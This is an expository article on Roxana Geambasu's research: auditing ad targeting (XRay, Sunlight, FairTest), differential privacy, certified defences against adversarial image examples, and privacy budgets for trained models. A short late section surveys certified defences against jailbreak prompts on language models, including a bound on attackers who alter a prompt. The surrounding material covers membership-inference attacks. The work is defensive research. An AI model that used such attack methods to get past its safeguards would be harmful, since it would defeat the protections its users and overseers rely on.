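# Roxana Geambasu on privacy and differential privacy in machine learning systems

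## Making companies' use of personal data visible, 2009 to 2017

Roxana Geambasu is a computer scientist at Columbia University who builds software systems that expose, measure or limit what companies do with personal data. Geambasu received a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2011 for work on giving people control over the data they keep in the cloud and on mobile devices, joined Columbia the same year and has held a tenured post there since 2020. Vanish (2009), a system from the doctoral years, made data such as messages unreadable after a set time. Geambasu's CV lists most of 2021 as a visiting researcher at Google and a contract post at Meta since January 2024. Both companies have funded parts of the research, which examines their business.

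Vanish kept data away from companies, but that kind of protection has drawbacks. People who encrypt all their email can no longer search it, and people who block every advertisement lose the ones they might have liked. In *XRay*, Geambasu's student Mathias Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014) argued that where protection is too cumbersome, people should at least be able to learn who handles their data and why. Earlier tools could track personal data only on a phone or in a browser, while XRay tracked it after it reached a company's servers.

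### Which email brought the advertisement

XRay treats a service such as Gmail as a black box, observing only the personal data that goes in (emails, watched videos, products on a wish list) and the visible results, such as advertisements or recommendations. It works out which inputs caused which outputs by comparing accounts that hold similar but not identical data, a method the team called differential correlation.

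The auditor opens extra accounts, known as shadow accounts. The software randomly decides, separately for each email and shadow account, whether to put a copy of the email in that account, so every account ends up with a different subset of the mail. It then reloads the accounts many times and records which ads appear in each. Suppose each email has a 50% chance of being copied to each account, and ten shadow accounts show an ad for a ski resort. If all ten contain an email about a skiing holiday, that email is the likely trigger, because any given unrelated email had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten.

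The same arithmetic keeps the number of accounts low. Each additional account that shows the ad halves the chance that an unrelated email fits the pattern by luck, so an auditor who doubles the number of emails needs only about one more such account. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that the number of accounts needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, under certain assumptions (chiefly that ads rarely appear in accounts that lack the targeted email). Using a separate account for every combination of emails would require exponentially many accounts.

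Real services are untidier than the skiing example, since an ad may miss some accounts that hold its target and turn up in a few that do not. XRay's main algorithm therefore works with probabilities. It assumes that an account with the targeted email sees the ad with probability p_in, and an account without it with a smaller probability p_out. For each email it sorts the shadow accounts into four groups and computes how likely the observed pattern would be if that email were the target:

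p_in^a × (1 − p_in)^b × p_out^c × (1 − p_out)^d

Here a is the number of accounts that contain the email and were shown the ad, b the number that contain it but were not shown the ad, c the number that lack it but were shown the ad, and d the number that lack it and were not shown the ad. The algorithm makes the same calculation for the possibility that the ad targets none of the emails, then picks the most likely explanation. XRay estimates the probabilities itself by starting from arbitrary values, making predictions, re-estimating the values from those predictions, and repeating until they settle. A second model counts how often an ad appears right beside a given email, and the final score is the average of the two models' scores.

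Amazon and YouTube explain their recommendations to users, so the team could check XRay's results against those explanations. With 20 inputs, XRay needed 8 shadow accounts on Amazon and 12 on YouTube to exceed 90% on both precision (the share of reported associations that are right) and recall (the share of true associations that the system finds). Gmail offered no explanations, so people, most of them project members, judged by eye which ads matched which emails. By that rougher standard, 121 of the 193 ads in a 20-email test were targeted, and XRay found 109 of them. The team also bought four Google ad campaigns on unusual keywords, including falconry and Chaldean poetry, and XRay traced all four to the right emails. The number of accounts needed on Gmail rose from 8 to 21 as the number of emails rose from 2 to 51.

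The method works poorly when several inputs concern the same subject, because they all attract the same ads and none stands out. When the team loaded Amazon wish lists with three products from each of six categories, recall dropped to 30%. To fix this, they had XRay identify inputs that draw similar outputs, put them in the same shadow accounts and test them as a group. Recall went back up to 93%.

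The team then wrote Gmail messages about illness, debt, race, sexuality and other sensitive matters. An ad for shamanic healing over the phone appeared 117 times across 16 shadow accounts, always beside the email about depression. The wording of other ads gave no hint of the subject that had triggered them, so a person who clicked could unknowingly disclose an illness. The team suggested that an insurer could aim one campaign at mail about cancer and another at mail about youth, give each its own web address, and quote higher premiums to visitors from the cancer campaign. This case was hypothetical, and the experiment was too small to show how common any such practice was.

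### Testing the guesses on fresh data

XRay's scores were accurate overall but gave no statistical measure of how far to trust any single finding, which an investigator with one suspicious ad needs. The following year, Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues rebuilt the analysis in *Sunlight* to provide that measure.

Anyone who searches thousands of ads for patterns will find some by luck, so a pattern must be tested on different data from the data that suggested it. Sunlight therefore splits the accounts at random into a training set and a testing set. On the training set, a sparse regression (a statistical method that explains each ad with as few inputs as possible) ranks the emails by relevance, and the software turns the top-ranked emails into a hypothesis, such as "accounts with email A or email B see this ad". It then uses the testing set to compute a p-value, the probability of a match at least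 this good if the emails had nothing to do with the ad. The experimenters can calculate this probability exactly because they assigned the emails at random. If each email goes to one account in five, and an ad appears in ten test accounts that all hold the email, the p-value is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million.

Running many tests can produce false findings even when each test is sound. Out of 1,000 false hypotheses, about 50 will pass the customary significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Sunlight offers two corrections. The Holm-Bonferroni method limits the probability of even one false finding in the entire list to 5%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli method, Sunlight's default, is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted to 5%.

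Both penalties grow with the number of hypotheses, so an algorithm that produces more hypotheses can end up with fewer that remain significant after correction. On one day of Gmail data, one of XRay's old algorithms produced 3,282 hypotheses, 836 of them with low p-values, while the regression produced 928, 486 of them with low p-values. After the Holm-Bonferroni correction, the regression had 80% more significant hypotheses than the old algorithm.

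On the Amazon and YouTube data from the XRay study, every association that Sunlight accepted was correct, compared with 81% and 93% for XRay. Sunlight had lower recall, finding 46% of the true associations on Amazon and 52% on YouTube, compared with 78% and 68% for XRay. Lécuyer and colleagues thought this trade-off was worthwhile because an investigator who follows up a false lead wastes time and money.

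Geambasu and her colleagues studied Gmail ads for 33 days in October and November 2014, using more than 300 emails distributed across 119 accounts. They recorded about 25 million ad displays and 19,543 distinct ads, of which Sunlight classified 2,890 (15%) as targeted. Some were targeted at emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money troubles, although Google stated on a help page that it did not target ads based on such information. For half of the targeted ads, at least 48% of displays appeared beside an email other than the one targeted, where a user would have little chance of guessing the connection.

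A second study covered ads across the web, using browsing profiles that had each visited a random selection of sites. Sunlight classed 931 of 19,807 ads as targeted, and 73% of those appeared only on the site they targeted. Ads for bongs and pipes were shown to profiles that had visited marijuana sites. These ads came from a Google advertising domain, despite a Google policy against ads that facilitate recreational drug use.

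### Subgroups in which an application treats people differently

Fake accounts cannot reveal every kind of harm. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office retailer Staples gave online discounts to shoppers who lived near a rival's store. Poorer customers tend to live farther from such stores, so they often paid more. The pricing formula did not use income, and invented profiles would not show the effect unless they included the link between income and address. Finding it takes data about real people, which the company's own developers are best placed to supply. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a testing tool built for those developers, and was presented at a European security conference in 2017.

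A developer gives FairTest a table of users with three kinds of column: the application's output (such as a price), protected attributes such as race, gender or income, and contextual attributes such as state or age, which the tool can use to divide users into groups. FairTest first measures how strongly the output is associated with the protected attribute in the whole population. It then tries dividing the users by each contextual attribute, averages the association over the resulting groups, and keeps the division with the highest average, provided that at least one group shows a stronger association than the population it came from. It repeats this within each group until further division brings no gain, the group falls below about 100 people, or the group's description grows too long. Because this search selects for strong associations, FairTest checks each group on held-out data and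 corrects for multiple testing, as Sunlight does.

The search matters because nationwide figures can hide differences within subgroups. In a simulation of the Staples scheme on US census data, the high price went to 6% of people with incomes below $50,000 and 6% of those with incomes above it. Among white Californians, it went to 8% of the lower-income group and 4% of the higher-income group.

The longest case study concerned a program that predicts how often a patient will go to hospital in the coming year, built by a method that had done well in a public competition. Its error grew with the patient's age, and FairTest found the effect strongest among people with earlier urgent-care treatment, where the average error was 1.07 for those aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger patients. An insurer who used such a program to set premiums could unintentionally treat older people unfairly. Tramèr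 and colleagues suspected that older patients' visits were harder to predict, so they ran the test again, accounting for the program's confidence in each prediction. The link between age and error almost vanished for high-confidence predictions but remained for the others. One remedy would be to adjust premiums only for patients with high-confidence predictions, who made up about half of the total.

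Each follow-up test of this sort depends on the last one's results, so the held-back data soon no longer provides an independent check. FairTest requires the developer to declare the number of investigations in advance, sets aside a separate test set for each, and allows no more than the declared number.

### What an association leaves open

XRay and Sunlight can support a stronger conclusion than FairTest because they assign inputs at random. If chance alone decides which accounts receive an email, and accounts with the email see an ad more often, then the email raised the probability of the ad. FairTest analyzes existing differences between people, so an unrecorded factor may explain the pattern it reports.

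Neither design reveals who made the decision or why. An advertiser may have chosen to target people with depression, or an algorithm may have learned from past clicks that the ad did well beside certain words. Lécuyer and colleagues stated that Sunlight could not distinguish these cases or assign responsibility among advertisers, ad networks and trackers. They added that results from invented profiles might not hold for the real population, and recommended using the tool to find leads for investigators who had other means, such as legal powers to question a company.

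XRay and Sunlight, which audit services from outside, also assume that the company will not try to thwart them. A company that wanted to could recognise the shadow accounts by their constant reloading and overlapping contents, then close them. The XRay team suggested that ordinary users might pool their ads instead, since a service can hardly shut out its real customers. A company can also end an audit unintentionally. Google stopped showing this type of ad in Gmail on 10 November 2014, while the Sunlight experiment was running, so nobody can now repeat the experiment.

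### Auditors for the web

Geambasu presented this research to regulators at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One of its commissioners attended a talk there in 2015, and in 2016 Geambasu presented Sunlight at the FTC's PrivacyCon conference, in a session on tools that reveal discrimination. Columbia Engineering's faculty profile, *Roxana Geambasu*, describes the aim as a web where users understand how their actions affect their privacy and services are accountable for how they use data.

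The fullest account of Geambasu's opinions from these years is in the National Academies' *Privacy Research and Best Practices* (2016), which summarises a 2015 workshop for US intelligence agencies. At the workshop, Geambasu argued that tools like XRay make users more aware and may put pressure on services to behave responsibly, and that journalists and agencies such as the FTC could use them too. Geambasu was more worried about the behind-the-scenes trade in data, because brokers whom users never deal with hold vast quantities of information and nobody can effectively track where it goes. Geambasu suggested making this trade explicitly legal and building infrastructure to enforce strict controls on it, but conceded that the idea might be controversial.

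Geambasu also proposed auditors for data practices that users cannot see. Carl Gunter, a computer scientist on the same panel, asked who the auditors would be, since people would trust neither a company nor the government. Geambasu pointed to finance, which has an established, if imperfect, auditing system. XRay and Sunlight relied on experiments from outside, which leave open who chose a target and why. A financial auditor reads the firm's own books, and an auditor with similar access to an ad network could look for those answers.

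Another panellist, Steven Bellovin, remarked that nobody can abuse data that does not exist. Geambasu agreed, but said that some companies keep data in case it proves useful later, and that they could at least lock away what they do not currently need. Pyramid, which Geambasu (2017) called a "selective data protection system", applied that idea to machine learning. It condenses past records into tables of counts that models can learn from, so a company can lock away most of the raw data.

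### Differential privacy

Exact counts can still reveal a person's private information. Suppose a clinic reports that 130 of its 1,000 patients have a certain illness. Someone who knows which of the other 999 have it can find out by subtraction whether the last patient does. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, guards against this by guaranteeing that adding or removing one record changes the probabilities of a computation's outputs only slightly.

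Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), say how slightly. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When epsilon is 0.5 and delta is zero, adding or removing one patient's record makes any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. An observer who sees what the clinic publishes can therefore learn little about whether the record was included, and the privacy loss is the amount they can learn. Delta allows rare outcomes that break this limit, and practitioners set it far below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of epsilon or delta give stronger protection.

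The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise in proportion to the computation's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change the result. A count has a sensitivity of 1. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, which here is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The clinic might then publish 132.4 instead of 130, and its figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. A sum of incomes needs far more noise because one rich person can change it by a large amount.

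After the noisy figure is released, people can round it, plot it, feed it to another program or process it in any other way without weakening the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original records. This property, called post-processing, later became the basis of PixelDP, a defence for image classifiers.

Repeating a question weakens the guarantee. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average of the answers would typically fall within about 0.3 of the true count, which would remove the protection. Composition is the rule for adding up such losses. In its simplest form, the epsilons add and so do the deltas, so 100 answers with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 50, which is too loose a limit to guarantee any meaningful privacy. More refined versions of the rule give lower totals for long series of computations.

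A data owner can therefore set a limit in advance, called the privacy budget, much as FairTest fixes the number of investigations. A budget of epsilon = 1 allows two counts at 0.5 each, or ten at 0.1 each with five times as much noise in each count. When the budget runs out, the owner has to stop answering questions about that data. This rule is awkward for a company that retrains its models every day, and Sage, a machine learning platform from 2019, was designed to solve that problem.

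## Using differential privacy to defend models against altered inputs, 2018 and 2019

An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. These errors matter most when a system acts on the prediction. For instance, a small sticker on a stop sign could make a self-driving car treat it as a yield sign.

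Geambasu, Lécuyer and three Columbia colleagues built a defence called PixelDP, which they first posted in 2018. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lécuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that robustness and differential privacy (DP) both require that a small change to the input not change the output much.

### Why earlier defences failed

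Most developers tested a defence by running known attacks against it, which didn't show whether it would stop new ones. One early defence, distillation, trained a second network on the outputs of the first, and attackers soon broke it. Other researchers argued that adversarial examples would rarely fool a moving camera because rotation and scaling would spoil them, but a later attack withstood both. Several defences added random noise, but too little. In slides for the 2019 conference talk, Lécuyer and colleagues called this an arms race "that attackers are winning".

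Adversarial training had held up best among existing defences. It generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. It offers no guarantee, because that would require finding the worst possible change to each image, which is intractable for common types of network. A few certified defences came with proofs, but they depended on the network's internal details and had worked only on small networks.

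### Pixels as records

PixelDP treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the classifier's scores satisfy DP with respect to the pixels, an attacker who alters a few pixels can change the probabilities of those scores only slightly.

Many attacks change every pixel a little, so the team measured the total size of a change with a norm. Most of their experiments used the 2-norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The infinity-norm is the largest change to any single value. PixelDP's guarantee covers every pair of images that differ by at most a chosen size, L.

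This use of DP protects predictions but not the privacy of the training data. A PixelDP model may still reveal details of the images it was trained on. Similarly, a model trained with DP to prevent such leaks may still misclassify adversarial examples.

### From noisy scores to a certificate

PixelDP adds random noise inside the network, so each run on the same image gives slightly different scores, and then picks the label with the highest average score. Write A(x) for the random score of one label on image x, E for the average over the noise, and α for the attacker's change. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then for every α up to size L,

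E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A(x + α)] + δ

The proof uses the fact that the average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under a curve that gives, for each threshold from 0 to 1, the probability that the score exceeds it. DP bounds this probability at every threshold, so it also bounds the area. The thresholds span a length of 1, so the δ terms add up to exactly δ. The rare outcomes that δ allows for can therefore move the average by at most δ, which the inequality already includes.

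Now let the leading label have an average score of p₁ and the runner-up p₂. The inequality implies that an attack cannot push the leader below (p₁ − δ) / e^ε. It also holds with the original and altered images swapped, so an attack cannot lift a rival above e^ε × p₂ + δ. The label is safe if the leader's lowest possible score is higher than the rival's highest, which rearranges to

p₁ > e^(2ε) × p₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

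With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.05, the settings in the team's experiments, and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 7.39 × 0.1 + 3.72 × 0.05, or about 0.92. This is just above 0.9, so the prediction fails the test at attack size L. With the same noise, epsilon shrinks in proportion to the size of the attack, so it is 0.5 for attacks of size L/2. The right-hand side then falls to about 0.40, and the prediction passes easily. PixelDP can also search for the largest attack size at which the prediction passes (about 0.98 L here, with delta held at 0.05) and report it with the prediction.

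### Adding the noise

The noise comes from a Laplace or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the Gaussian case its standard deviation is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ × L / ε

where Δ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, meaning the most that they can magnify a change to the image. With the settings above and a sensitivity of 1, σ is about 2.5 L.

The simplest place to add the noise is the image itself, where the sensitivity is 1. The team generally added it after the first layer, whose sensitivity they could calculate from its weights. Deeper in the network, the sensitivity bound is the product of the bounds for each layer, which becomes too loose to be useful. Everything after the noise counts as post-processing, so the guarantee also holds for the final scores, as long as no connection bypasses the noise layer.

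The network also has to train with noise, because otherwise its certified accuracy is close to zero. But training tends to enlarge the weights before the noise layer, which makes the noise too small to support the guarantee. PixelDP therefore adjusts those weights during training to keep the sensitivity at or below 1.

Nobody can calculate the exact average scores of a large network, so PixelDP runs the network on each image many times with fresh noise and averages the results. It then computes a confidence interval for each label's average score and applies the test using the lower bound for the top label and the highest upper bound among the other labels. With 10 labels, 300 runs and 95% confidence, a standard bound gives a margin of about plus or minus 0.10. The example above would still pass at L/2, since the top label would count as 0.8 against a threshold of about 0.68. Because the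 averages are estimates, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which more runs can reduce.

PixelDP can average out the noise without a privacy budget because, unlike the clinic that publishes patient counts, it is not protecting private information.

For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the team trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise after its first layer. This took far less work than training a full network with noise. They placed the auto-encoder in front of Inception-v3, a classifier that Google had already trained, and briefly tuned the combination. Inception receives only the auto-encoder's noisy output, so the guarantee extends to its predictions without any change to Inception's structure.

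### Accuracy, with and without an attacker

Noise costs accuracy even when nobody attacks. Lécuyer and colleagues reported these figures for ordinary accuracy on five sets of test images:

| Test images | No defence | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 categories) | 78.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% |
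| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% |

On ImageNet, the model built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% against changes smaller than 0.09, and the model built for L = 0.3 had 40% against changes up to 0.2. These were the first such guarantees for a data set and network of that scale. More noise extends the certificates to larger changes but lowers accuracy on small ones. The conference slides compare two ImageNet models, one with an ordinary accuracy of 68% and a noisier one with 58%. For changes of size 0.05, certified accuracy was 63% for the first model and 53% for the noisier one. At size 0.1, it was zero for the first and still 49% for the noisier one.

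Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a change of size 0.1 moves each colour value by about a twentieth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of size 0.52, well outside the certified range, was enough to make the undefended Inception network confuse a giant panda with a teddy bear. The sticker on the stop sign is also well outside the range, since moving a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum is a change of size 1.

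The models resisted actual attacks much larger than those they could certify against. The team tested them with a leading attack, strengthened by averaging over the noise. At size 0.5, the attack cut the undefended ImageNet model's accuracy to 11%, while the L = 0.1 model stayed above 60%. This result is encouraging, but the same kind of evidence had supported the broken defences.

The same caution applies to the comparison with an earlier certified defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. On SVHN, under attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP classified more than 55% of images correctly, while the earlier defence classified fewer than 20% correctly. Both figures are measured accuracy under one attack, not certified accuracy. PixelDP also used a much larger network, which the earlier method could not handle, and Wong and Kolter had designed their defence for infinity-norm attacks.

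PixelDP fell behind the earlier defence against larger infinity-norm attacks. At an infinity-norm of 0.03, its accuracy on SVHN was 22.8%, compared with 32.7% for the earlier defence. Its certified guarantees fell even further short. To match the earlier defence's guarantee at an infinity-norm of 0.01, PixelDP would have needed to certify 2-norm changes of 0.56, but it reached similar certified accuracy only at about 0.1. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledged the gap and called for a version designed for the infinity-norm.

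PixelDP added at most 1.5% to training time but made prediction much slower. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image typically took 300 runs of the model and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. Picking a label without a certificate took about 25 runs.

### A tighter bound without differential privacy

PixelDP's certificates were also smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the method of classifying many noisy copies of an image but replaced the proof. Suppose the leading label wins a share p₁ of the noisy runs and the runner-up a share p₂. They proved that no change with a 2-norm below

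R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. To find this limit, they considered every classifier that could have produced those shares and worked out which would be easiest to fool. It is one that divides the images with a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's change. Since such a classifier might be the real one, nobody can certify a larger radius from the shares alone.

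If 0.9 and 0.1 in the earlier example are shares of runs, the formula gives a radius of about 3.25 L, more than three times what PixelDP's proof allows with the same noise. Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. They renamed the technique randomized smoothing because their proof no longer used DP.

Lécuyer, by then at the University of British Columbia, later returned to DP with Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) showed that a newer formulation of DP yields exactly the same radius, so the original looseness came from describing privacy loss with only epsilon and delta. The DP version also supports composition, which allows a defence to work in several steps. In their design, a first noisy pass over the image picks out the relevant regions and masks the rest. A second pass then needs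 less noise, because an infinity-norm attacker has less left to alter. Composition accounts for both passes, so the final certificate remains valid.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. The infinity-norm remains difficult because converting a 2-norm radius to an infinity-norm radius means dividing it by the square root of the number of values in the image, a factor of more than 500 for the pictures in the PixelDP experiments. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this factor is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

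### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Randomized smoothing still takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the 2019 procedure takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues cut the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten by replacing most of the noisy runs with a calculation on the network's output probabilities.

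A rival approach uses no noise. It builds the network from layers that never magnify a change, so the gap between the top two scores gives a guaranteed safe radius after a single run. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. The result at a radius of 1 is 8 points higher than that of earlier networks of this type, but below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019.

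Neither approach certifies that an answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays wrong under small changes. The attention layers in a transformer, the design behind most language models, can magnify a change without limit, and the paper reports that nobody has certified a transformer against changes comparable in size to those certified for older convolutional image networks.

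Smoothing has a more basic problem with text because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore calls for a reformulated theory. Some methods randomly mask words instead of adding Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) describes work on text as limited and notes how much computation it takes to run a large language model many times for each certificate. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate a lower bound on how often a randomised defence holds when an attacker may alter a prompt by a set distance. In one application, the defence holds if the model does not answer "sure" to the attacker's prompt. The bound does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

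### Differential privacy as a general foundation

In *Security and Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, a talk given at MIT and Princeton, Geambasu argued that best-effort protection was not good enough for machine learning, which was becoming part of the code behind cars and major financial decisions. Geambasu said DP could guarantee security, stability and transparency as well as privacy, but needed to be adapted to be practical. As evidence, Geambasu presented PixelDP and Sage, the team's platform for training many models under a privacy budget. The talk's abstract does not discuss wider risks from AI, such as losing control of advanced systems.

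The argument that differential privacy (DP) can make models more secure and stable holds within narrow limits. PixelDP used DP's existing post-processing property to give large image classifiers their first provable protection against altered inputs. But the protection covers only small changes, and for several years the best proof of it did not use DP. Since then, DP's distinctive contribution has been composition, which has brought modest gains so far.

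The claim that DP improves transparency has less support. A certificate shows how far an image can change before the label might change, which helps the user decide when to call in a person. On CIFAR-10, a PixelDP model gave certificates of at least 0.05 to more than 60% of images, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. But a certificate does not explain why the model produced the label, which was part of the problem Geambasu described. One application of DP also does not provide all the guarantees at once, so a developer who wants both robust predictions and private training data has to add noise separately for each.

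## Limiting what many trained models reveal together, 2019 to 2025

A messaging company controls who may read its users' messages, but it may also train an autocomplete model, a chatbot and a recommender on them, then install the models on phones, share them between teams and let anyone query them. Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, called this a "dangerous double standard". Researchers had already shown that autocomplete models trained on email could retain social security and credit card numbers, though companies may assume that a model combines too many people's data to expose any one of them.

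The team's platform, Sage, uses differential privacy (DP) to limit what all the models trained on a stream of data reveal together. It extends TensorFlow-Extended, Google's software for training and deploying models.

In Elliott (2019), *Keeping Sensitive Data Private*, an article for Columbia's engineering magazine, Geambasu says that AI and machine learning are "extremely data hungry" and drive companies to "aggressive data collection". Geambasu saw good reasons to share data, but said that people willing to share only models could secure them "with mathematical guarantees". At the time, Geambasu was applying the approach to clinical data with Columbia's medical school and NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital.

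### What an attacker gains from several models

Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) argue in *DPolicy* that companies cannot judge each model release separately, because models that may each reveal little about whether a person's record was in their training data can reveal more together. In their example, an attacker who studies one model ends up 75% sure, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a second model trained on the same person's data gives independent evidence of equal strength, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%.

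Companies also release updated versions of the same model, often daily or weekly. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, including Geambasu, 2022) examines what an attacker can learn by comparing versions. In the simplest case, a company could publish the average of 1,000 people's records, each with 100 attributes, and publish an updated average after ten more people join. With so many people, neither average alone reveals who is in the data. But an attacker can multiply each average by the number of people and subtract the first total from the second to get the total for the ten newcomers. That group is small enough for the attacker to test whether a particular person belongs to it.

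Nobody can subtract neural networks this way, so the team's attack measures how badly each version predicts a given record and takes the difference or ratio of the two errors. A large improvement suggests that the record was in the update. The team proved, under realistic assumptions, that an attacker who learns only whether each version classified the record correctly, and not the size of its error, gains nothing from seeing the old version.

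In one experiment, the team trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothing and updated it with ten more. The attack correctly identified whether a picture was in the update 79% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks that used only the updated model and 50% for guessing. With 320 new pictures, its accuracy was 70%. These attackers could calibrate their threshold on a mix of pictures from the update and other pictures. That is a strong assumption, but attackers who calibrated on their own stand-in model did about as well. Abrupt changes in the data increased the risk because the model had to fit the new examples more closely.

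DP training weakened the attack. At an epsilon of 0.26, 59% of the records the best attack picked out were in the update, compared with 50% for guessing. The protection was only modest at large values of epsilon. A company that releases a new version every day therefore needs a limit on the total privacy loss across the series, as well as a limit for each version.

### Charging only the data that a model used

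Composition provides such a total, but the usual way of applying it counts every training run, or query, against a single privacy budget for the entire stream. Once that budget is used up, the company cannot train even on data it collects later.

Existing workarounds had other drawbacks. A company could train separately on each day's data and average the results, but each day would then need its own noise. For a sum over 100 days, the combined noise would typically be ten times as large as noise added only once. Or the company could use each data point for one query and then discard it, but that would leave too little data for large models.

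Sage divides the stream into blocks, such as one day's data each, and gives every block its own budget. A query can combine any blocks that have enough budget left, with noise added once for the whole set, and Sage charges the loss only to those blocks. Lécuyer and colleagues called this method block composition. Here is an example with a ceiling of epsilon = 1:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
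|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Query 3 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The privacy loss for the stream is 0.9, the highest total for any block. Ordinary accounting would add the three queries to get 1.2, so it would not have allowed the third. When block 5 arrives, it has a full budget of 1. A fourth query at 0.2 could use blocks 3, 4 and 5, but not blocks 1 and 2. It would use up the rest of block 3's budget, and Sage would retire that block so that training programs could never access it again.

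The proof follows a single record. It belongs to one block, and a query that does not use this block behaves the same way whether or not the record exists. Only the queries that use the block can reveal anything about the record, so

stream loss = max over blocks k of (sum of ε_i over all queries i that use block k)

The deltas add up in the same way. Developers may choose the blocks and the budget for each query after seeing earlier results, as long as no block exceeds its ceiling.

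Real streams complicate the argument because released models influence later data. If a company trains a recommender on Monday's clicks, the recommender's suggestions affect what people click on Tuesday. One extra click on Monday could therefore change thousands of Tuesday's records, and two streams that initially differed by one record would then differ in many blocks.

The proof handles this by comparing the two streams given the same released models. Once the recommender is fixed, Monday's extra click cannot otherwise affect Tuesday's data, so those data are equally likely in both streams and training on them adds no privacy loss for that click. The privacy loss already counted against Monday's block covers the click's effect on the recommender, and users' responses to it count as post-processing. The argument would fail if the company also trained a recommender on the same clicks without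 DP, because the extra click could then affect Tuesday's data through that model.

### Training until a model passes

Differential privacy adds noise both when a model trains and when the developer tests it, since test results can leak data too. Noise in the test can let a poor model pass by luck. Sage guards against this with a stricter test and, if the model does not pass, tries again with more data or a larger privacy budget. The team called this procedure privacy-adaptive training.

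To test a model's average error, Sage adds noise to the number of test examples and to their total error. It then lowers the noisy count and raises the noisy total, in case the noise made the model look better than it is. With epsilon = 1, errors between 0 and 1, and a 5% allowance for wrong decisions, each correction is about 6.8. For a model with 10,000 test examples and a target error of 0.003, the total error may be at most 30, so a correction of that size is substantial. Sage also adds a statistical margin in case the test examples were unusually easy, and accepts the model only if the resulting error estimate meets the target.

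Each retry doubles either the data or the budget. If a model fails at epsilons of 0.1 and 0.2 and passes at 0.4, the failed attempts use a total of 0.3, less than the successful one. Because half the final budget was not enough, the whole search uses at most four times the smallest budget that would have worked.

The team tested Sage on 37 million New York taxi rides, predicting how long each would take, and 45 million advertisement records, predicting clicks. They checked every accepted model on 100,000 fresh examples. The table gives the share of accepted models that missed their targets:

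| Training and test | Taxi rides | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| No DP, ordinary test | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| DP, ordinary test | 37.9% | 25.2% |
| DP, statistical test without noise correction | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Sage | 0.51% | 0.23% |

Most of the improvement came from the statistical test, which required considerably more data even without DP. The DP part of the test added little to that requirement, except for the linear taxi model, where it doubled the amount of data.

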